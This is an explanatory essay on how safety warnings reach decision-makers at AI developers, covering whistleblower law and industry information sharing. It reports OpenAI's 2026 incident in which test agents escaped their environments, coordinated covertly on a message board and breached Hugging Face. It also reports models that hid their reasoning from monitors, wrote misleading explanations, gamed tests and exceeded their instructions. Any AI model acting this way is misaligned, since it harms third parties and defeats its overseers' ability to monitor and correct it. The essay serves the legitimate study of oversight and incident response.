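Vaughan's theory explains the years of approvals better than it explains the decision on the final evening. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that the joint could cost lives. He had not come to see the damage as normal, and his managers overruled him. He later testified that the usual burden of proof was reversed that night, and the engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. When the evidence of a hazard is weak, this rule makes it almost certain that work will continue, because nobody can prove much.

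### Channels inside a company

Companies have several ways to pass a concern on from the person who first had it. Details vary, but a typical arrangement looks like this.

| Channel | Who hears the warning | Who must answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Team discussion | Colleagues on the project | Nobody, unless the team leader gives the result to a named person |
| Premortem | The project team, before the work starts | The project leader, who can change the plan |
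| Blameless incident review | Those involved, then anyone who reads the write-up | The person responsible for each repair |
| Shared incident log | Every team with access | Whoever sorts the entries, if anyone has that job |
| Safety advisory group | Senior safety staff | The company's leadership |
| Confidential report to the board | One or more directors | The board |

Talking over odd results takes little effort, but groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" experiments, in which they divide the evidence so that nobody can find the right answer alone. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 of these studies in 2012. Groups with divided evidence were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups in which every member had all the evidence. A chair could respond to this tendency by asking each engineer in turn for something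 that only she has seen.

In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. Explaining the failure is everyone's task, so nobody is singled out as the pessimist. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method in 2010 on 178 people reviewing a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that it lowered confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. This is useful if people start out overconfident, but the experiment could not show whether their plans would fail less often. A premortem may also help later, because a team that has written down "the agents find a way to contact each other" is more likely to recognise the first signs of this happening.

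In a blameless incident review, the people involved in a failure reconstruct what each of them knew at the time and look for ways to fix the system, on the understanding that nobody will be disciplined for an honest mistake. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples in 2013 and found that teams and individuals who held debriefs performed about 25% better on average. They studied debriefs in general and didn't isolate the effect of removing blame. A review also happens only if somebody declares an incident, so an anomaly that everyone dismisses never gets reviewed.

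A shared log could let Chen discover that Ana's anomaly appeared in his own project last month, but people forget to write in it or don't bother. David Classen and colleagues used several methods to check 795 patient records at three American hospitals in 2011 and found 393 cases of harm. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. AI developers have an advantage here because automated monitors can log incidents without anyone having to report them. METR, the independent evaluator, wants companies to log incidents of AI misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had itself documented dozens of such incidents across the major AI companies.

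A safety advisory group brings the warning to people with more authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders must approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. There is little systematic evidence on how well such groups work, but individual decisions offer some. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

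That case went well because the framework already had a category for what the tests found. Under the same framework, a "High" capability rating restricts a model's deployment, and only a "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development. An odd event while training a model that nobody plans to release could easily fall under neither level. OpenAI later called its original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

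A confidential report to the board bypasses managers. In its October 2024 safety framework, for example, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the officer in charge of the framework, or to directors if the complaint was about that officer. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. As in Edmondson's hospitals, many reports may be a good sign, though well-run companies may simply attract both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

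Directors may also find it hard to act on what they hear. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman after senior staff had privately complained to directors about his conduct. Most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The complaints mainly concerned his honesty and management, so the episode is poor evidence about technical warnings, but it showed that a board's ability to use its formal power can depend on employees' support.

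### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, set puzzles for AI agents, which are models that can run code and take other actions. The agents were supposed to work in closed environments without contact with one another, but they exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it on 26 August show that staff had noticed parts of this behaviour about six weeks before the break-in.

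| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The message board survived until early July |
| 27 June | After an automated alert, responders traced odd network activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
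| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | An automated alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to the breach the next day |

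The second warning came two weeks before the break-in began on 11 July, and the third came six days before. On 17 July OpenAI was still asking Hugging Face about the breach as a possible victim.

OpenAI's account does not name the team that saw the message board in late May or explain whom it told. The 27 June responders also found the board, and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that they were a different team. Yet the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. At least two groups at the company therefore knew something that the people in charge on 5 July needed to know.

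Those people thought they were dealing with a security fault, so they closed the weaknesses they had found, and their repair happened to wipe the message board. It did little about agents that had learned to look for each other, though it would have been a sensible response to a broken server. The agents had built a new board by 8 July. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several kinds of specialist. Much like the groups in the hidden-profile experiments, the staff had the evidence split between them.

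Familiarity may have played a part too. Models have long cheated on tests, mostly through simple shortcuts, and staff who had often seen this could have assumed that another agent behaving oddly was doing the same. Vaughan's theory would predict this reasoning, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that anyone reasoned this way.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Better monitoring can help only with the first problem. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and the responders investigated, but the run continued. OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for the advice to let it continue.

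OpenAI's monitoring also had large gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company said it had closely watched only its "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests.

### The outside investigation

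OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the July message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. More than a thousand messages appeared within hours of the first. The company's systems therefore held a lot of evidence that no person was reading.

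The three investigators studied the agents, not the staff, and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its repair plans. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. Nobody outside the company has published an examination of why the late-May observation went no further.

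Jackson and Ford object that the company whose models escaped chose both the investigators and what they could see. The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Zvi praised the investigators' work but was disappointed in OpenAI's report. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he complains of "a distinct lack of self-reflection" about decisions and safety culture.

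OpenAI writes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it writes only that they "could have". A blameless review would also cover what the May team thought it had seen, whom it could have told and what it expected to happen if it spoke up. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs, so it may publish answers later.

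### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the incident and did not restart a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It also began writing clearer rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The behaviours to be escalated now include unauthorised coordination between agents.

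OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both targets hold, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour. The run on 27 June continued because nobody had decided that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, responders would need a good reason to let a run continue after a severe alert, which is the burden of proof that Boisjoly wanted for Challenger.

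OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring after learning what this incident looked like, and the next one may look different. The estimate also covers only the alert, not whether the people who received it would have stopped the run.

False alarms will make their job harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 runs in 100,000 are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags one harmless run in a thousand. Staff will receive about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. After a few weeks, an engineer could reasonably expect the next alert to be false, and deviance becomes normal when everyone expects that. A rule that requires a pause helps only as long as people don't learn to declare alarms false too quickly. OpenAI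 could check for this by planting test alerts and recording how responders handle them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a company must make a reasoned, written case that its system is safe. OpenAI calls its version early guidelines. If this works, an unexplained anomaly would leave a gap in a document that someone has to sign before training continues.

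### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its own actions (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

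This warning had several advantages over the one in May. OpenAI already had a test for the behaviour, so nobody had to argue that an odd log entry was worth attention, and it had the previous model's scores for comparison. Most importantly, a launch was weeks away, so somebody had to look at the results and decide. The team that saw the message board in May had no such deadline.

Comparing each new model with the previous one is a useful check, but without a fixed standard, what counts as acceptable can drift, as it did with the O-rings. If a company accepts every model that is no more than 5% worse than the last, the fifth new model could be 28% worse than the original (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

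It isn't known who at OpenAI first objected to the release, or whether anyone argued for going ahead, so the case is better evidence for tests that can stop a release than for staff who speak up. The decision also came two months after a public embarrassment, when another failure would have been especially damaging. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether such a model reaches the public. Different executives could have seen the same scores and released the model.

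A company that shelves a model may still use it internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation, introduced for that earlier model, that could block a model before staff used it. This moves the decision closer to when the first warning signs appear.

### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, by November many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

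The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work, and might hold back "even when it costs us".

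Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are. Trask's figures for the July statement imply that the two companies together employed roughly 16,000 people, and some of Axios' sources worked at neither. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But two dozen sources are enough to make it unlikely that Mills was hearing from a few isolated malcontents.

The warnings may have reached the top, since Altman and Anthropic's head of alignment research had both publicly described similar dangers. Executives may have heard their staff and disagreed about what to do, in which case better channels would not resolve the disagreement. A written reply to each serious concern, with reasons, would at least let employees tell a considered refusal from neglect, and it would give directors a record to examine.

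Keeping the strongest models inside the company would not make these channels less important. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face breach supports this. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. No customer or outside tester could have noticed anything odd about it in May, so the warning could come only from OpenAI's own staff. In November, OpenAI began bringing in outside evaluators to work on its premises, as announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, so the next such warning may not depend on staff alone.

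## What protects employees who raise a warning?

Ana could lose her job for raising a warning because she works for the company she would be criticising, unlike an outside evaluator who finds something alarming at OpenAI. If her manager dismisses the strange test result, she has roughly four choices.

| Choice | Who is likely to listen | What it may cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it again inside the company | Senior managers, safety staff, perhaps a director | Her standing with her manager, or a promotion |
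| Go to a regulator | A few officials, who may lack the expertise or the power to act | Her job, if the company finds out and she can't prove why it dismissed her |
| Speak in public and stay | Journalists, legislators and staff at rival companies | Her job, and possibly a lawsuit over confidential information |
| Resign and speak | The same people, who may take her more seriously | Her salary, any shares she hasn't yet earned, and her access to new evidence |

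Raising a warning inside the company first usually makes sense, because only the company can stop a training run the same day. A public statement reaches every rival at once, so it can create common knowledge across the field. But Ana can't include much technical detail without revealing secrets, and other engineers would need that detail to check whether she is right.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees they could identify by name as having exposed a fraud, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties. An investigation could at least confirm the wrongdoing those employees exposed, but an engineer who warns of a hazard may never be proved right, especially if the company listens and the harm never happens.

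### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI released former staff from the promise.

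Secret terms like these also mislead the people who stay. If Ana doesn't know that an agreement stops former colleagues from criticizing the company, she may conclude from their silence that they had no criticism.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk, let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after every other route has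 failed. Companies have good reason to resist this last request, since the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. That is a big change, although the 2026 statement didn't accuse any employer of wrongdoing.

The terms improved in 2024. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and promised not to enforce them against people raising safety concerns. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October. The companies could later change these promises, so campaigners turned to legislation.

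### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has whistleblower rules specifically for frontier developers. They protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law excludes contractors. It probably covers an employee who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not one who works on pretraining, even though that person may be the first to see a new ability appear.

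Ana can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. She needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but not proof. She can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over her or the power to investigate. The act doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist.

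Ana can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. If her company skips a test it promised in its framework, she can report the violation without having to argue about how many people might die.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The monthly updates should help with the common belief that speaking up changes nothing. The quarterly updates may come too late for directors to do much, since OpenAI's agents went from using an improvised message board to breaking into Hugging Face in about six weeks.

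If the company punishes Ana, she only has to show that her report probably contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee thinking of speaking up knows that outsiders couldn't judge her case either.

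### European and federal law

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects many more groups of people than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove it had another reason. People can report to their company or directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous online reporting channel since November 2025.

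The directive also protects people who go public if an authority has taken no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It is less clear how much these protections would help an engineer with an American contract in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

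The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not voted on the amendment as of August. It usually passes the defence bill in December, so it may decide on the amendment by then.

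Other federal proposals could weaken the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would override such laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a September Senate draft would also override them. Depending on the final wording, federal law could override SB 53's whistleblower rules before anyone has tested them in court.

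### Dangers that break no law

Suppose that in May 2026 an OpenAI engineer had seen the agents' message board, believed that the agents might break into another company, and told a government agency. She would have been right, but it isn't clear that any law would have protected her. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example to explain that American law generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, though New York's is an exception. SB 53 would have protected her only if she expected catastrophic damage or could point to a breach of the act.

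Federal trade-secret law has the same limitation. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who has to reveal how a model works to explain why it is dangerous may therefore have no immunity if no suspected lawbreaking is involved.

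Grassley's bill would cover a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Federal employees have worked under this standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The risk of encouraging mistaken or self-serving reports seems manageable when reports go to officials who can check them privately, and a needless inquiry does far less harm than a missed hazard.

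The AI Act also narrows the gap, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger may therefore already be violating the Act. If so, a European employee can report the failure as a breach.

Even Grassley's standard wouldn't cover most early warning signals. Ana's single odd log entry is neither substantial nor specific. The law would protect her only after she investigated further, which she can't do without her colleagues' help. She therefore still depends on her company being willing to listen.

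### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's (2026) summary, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

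Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they ever went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and each offers a different explanation.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation. In a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

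Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had access to for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages were mixed with her own, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed violations of clear policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also claimed to have found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but Forlini notes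 that it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The two sides agree on little beyond the fact that the dismissals happened and concerned the handling of sensitive information. OpenAI insists that the rules were clear, while the three write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Both could be partly right, since a general rule against sharing secrets can be clear and still leave Korbak unsure what METR's investigators were allowed to know.

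They also disagree about motive. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Nothing published establishes this, and Wang's email problem doesn't fit it especially well. But OpenAI's reference to further misconduct can't be assessed without details. The researchers deny leaking to The Information for its September article about a model design that might be harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

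OpenAI may have decent reasons for its silence, since employers often avoid discussing individual staff in public to protect privacy and in case of a lawsuit. But OpenAI could still have given each of the employees involved a written explanation, and Korbak's account suggests that he, at least, didn't get one.

### Confidentiality and the fear of outside contact

A frontier developer has good reasons to keep some information secret. An account of how agents escaped a test environment may also show readers how to attack it, and a rival could copy a training method from a few sentences. An executive's inbox may hold personnel records or details of a planned share offering. Outside evaluators also benefit from confidentiality, because a company that expects leaks will show them less. If the three did break clear rules about such information, their expertise in safety did not excuse it.

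The three argue that what happened to them will make their former colleagues afraid to talk to outside experts. This is plausible. Suppose Korbak's successor talks to METR 50 times a year and thinks each conversation has a 1% chance of breaking a rule that nobody has spelled out. Her risk of doing something that could end her career would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, over the year. A colleague who talks to outsiders once a year would face a 1% risk. Unclear rules are hardest on people whose job is to work with outsiders, and the easiest way to reduce their risk is to say less.

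Nobody has reliably measured whether this has happened. The letter is evidence of what three dismissed employees fear, and they published it only a week after leaving. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or cutting back outside access. The company later brought evaluators onto its premises in November, which counts against the worst version of that fear. But a formal programme can continue while researchers stop making the informal calls in which they might mention something odd. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they had avoided such a call and what they thought the rules were.

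Uncertainty about outside contact at OpenAI predates 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. According to Aschenbrenner's later account, which Zvi covers in *OpenAI #8*, the alleged leak was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. The company disagreed about what was sensitive. More than two years later, Balesni described much the same precaution.

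Whistleblower law would probably do little for employees who talk to outside evaluators. METR is a private organisation, so telling it something is different from telling the attorney general, and most of these conversations are ordinary technical work with no accusation in them. A written policy would help more. It could list what staff may discuss with each approved evaluator and name someone who must answer questions about unclear cases within a day. The three asked for clear rules like these, and OpenAI should want them too, because a dismissal is easier to justify when the employee has broken a specific written rule.

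### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought neither was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were caught in a race to build the technology first because they trusted nobody else to do it safely.

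Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Dario Amodei then replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

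The blogger counted 169 million views of Coxon's thread by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn in 2024. Views are a crude measure, because one person can account for several and many people scroll past without reading. News of the Hugging Face breach had also primed the audience. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and public agreement from current employees may partly explain it.

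Coxon's resignation also had some effect in Congress. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites anonymous Semafor sources who said the resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. In the headline, however, LaCasse attributes Congress's focus on AI to cyberattacks by AI. The resignation probably sped up action that the attacks had already made likely.

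Coxon had mostly made public a judgement about the companies, and his colleagues confirmed it with their own judgements. Hubinger could say that AI might kill everyone without revealing any confidential test results. Such statements are fairly safe for an employee whose chief executive shares the concern, and they can build common knowledge quickly. But they couldn't have helped another company's engineers look for a particular fault in their own models, and the details that would help are the ones most likely to get an employee dismissed.

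### What a company loses when someone resigns

The people who resign over safety are likely to be the ones who would have spoken up next time. If three members of a team each have an independent 50% chance of objecting to a dangerous run, the chance that at least one objects is 87.5%. That falls to 75% if one of the three resigns and to 50% if two do, even though the team may be nearly as large as before and just as good at building models.

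The loss looks worse under Granovetter's model. In the company where thresholds run from 0 to 99, suppose the engineer with threshold 0 resigns in protest. If her colleagues count that as speaking up, the engineer with threshold 1 speaks up too, and so does everyone else in turn. Hubinger and Marks may have responded to Coxon in roughly this way. But when the next hazard appears, the engineer with threshold 0 is gone, and none of the remaining 99 will speak first.

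OpenAI has been through this on a larger scale. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had left. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes how Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly reaffirmed their commitment to safety after the departures that May, including Leike's. Giving reassurances is easier than replacing someone who knows the systems well and is willing to argue with executives.

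When an employee leaves, the field loses less than the company does. Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo became a well-known forecaster. OpenAI also hired new safety staff, including Wang and Balesni. But anyone who leaves stops seeing new evidence. Coxon can describe what he saw up to September, but if a model that Anthropic trained in October behaves strangely, someone who stayed will have to notice and decide whether to speak up.

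## What do rival AI companies tell one another about dangers?

Suppose Ana's company investigates her warning, learns why its model tried to reach an outside computer, and fixes the fault. Four rivals may be training models with the same fault. Unless somebody tells them, their engineers will have to find it themselves, perhaps after it has done damage.

Rival AI companies might hear about a danger from an industry body, a published paper, an evaluator that works with several companies, or a government that has received an incident report. The industry body is the only one that companies set up to warn each other in private, so it is also the hardest to judge from outside.

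### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. Twenty months later, on 28 March 2025, it announced that all its member companies had signed an information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that they may share.

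| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do something it should refuse |
| Threats | Attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it | The methods of a group that is trying to steal a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | A test result suggesting that a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own |

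The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 would probably have belonged in the third category, because the Forum's examples include model autonomy. OpenAI could therefore have told Anthropic and Google about it under the agreement. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise that the message board mattered, and even then sharing the information would have been voluntary.

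Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive what other members share. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses for this information, all tied to safety or security. For instance, a company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to build a filter or to generate examples that train its own model to refuse. It may not use what it learns to make a more capable product. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

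The limit on use is presumably hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns that a rival's model has acquired a new skill can't forget that the skill is achievable. The Forum hasn't published the agreement itself, so outsiders can't tell what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member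 companies, but it didn't describe any.

This is encouraging, but the Forum is reporting on its own work, and it gave no figures. Outsiders can't tell how many reports members exchanged, how quickly a typical report reached the others, or whether the recipients fixed anything. The Future of Life Institute, which reviews companies' safety practices, also found it unclear exactly how members use the agreement.

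The Forum's public examples are also mostly about flaws and defences. None describes a company telling its rivals that a model had developed a dangerous ability, though an early warning could help most in that case.

Companies outside the Forum, including the Chinese developers and Elon Musk's xAI, get none of this. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data or model failures with others in the industry. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion.

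### Evidence from cybersecurity

Efforts to get competitors to warn each other began much earlier in cybersecurity than in AI. In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, where companies exchange news of attacks, and banks opened theirs in 1999.

The best-documented failure is a related government system called Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security opened to companies in 2016. It automatically passes on technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that spreads malicious software. A 2015 law protected participating companies from lawsuits. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 companies and other organisations outside the federal government were receiving information from the system, while only six were sending any. One contributor can pass on reports from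 many companies, so more than six may have been sharing, but most participants were clearly only receiving information.

According to a 2024 report by the department's inspector general, the number of indicators shared also fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal agency stopped contributing.

Listening without contributing makes sense for each company. In a made-up example, six companies each find ten different flaws a year. If they all share, each knows of all 60. If only two share, those two each know of 20, while the four silent companies each know of 30. The two that share also have the work of writing the reports.

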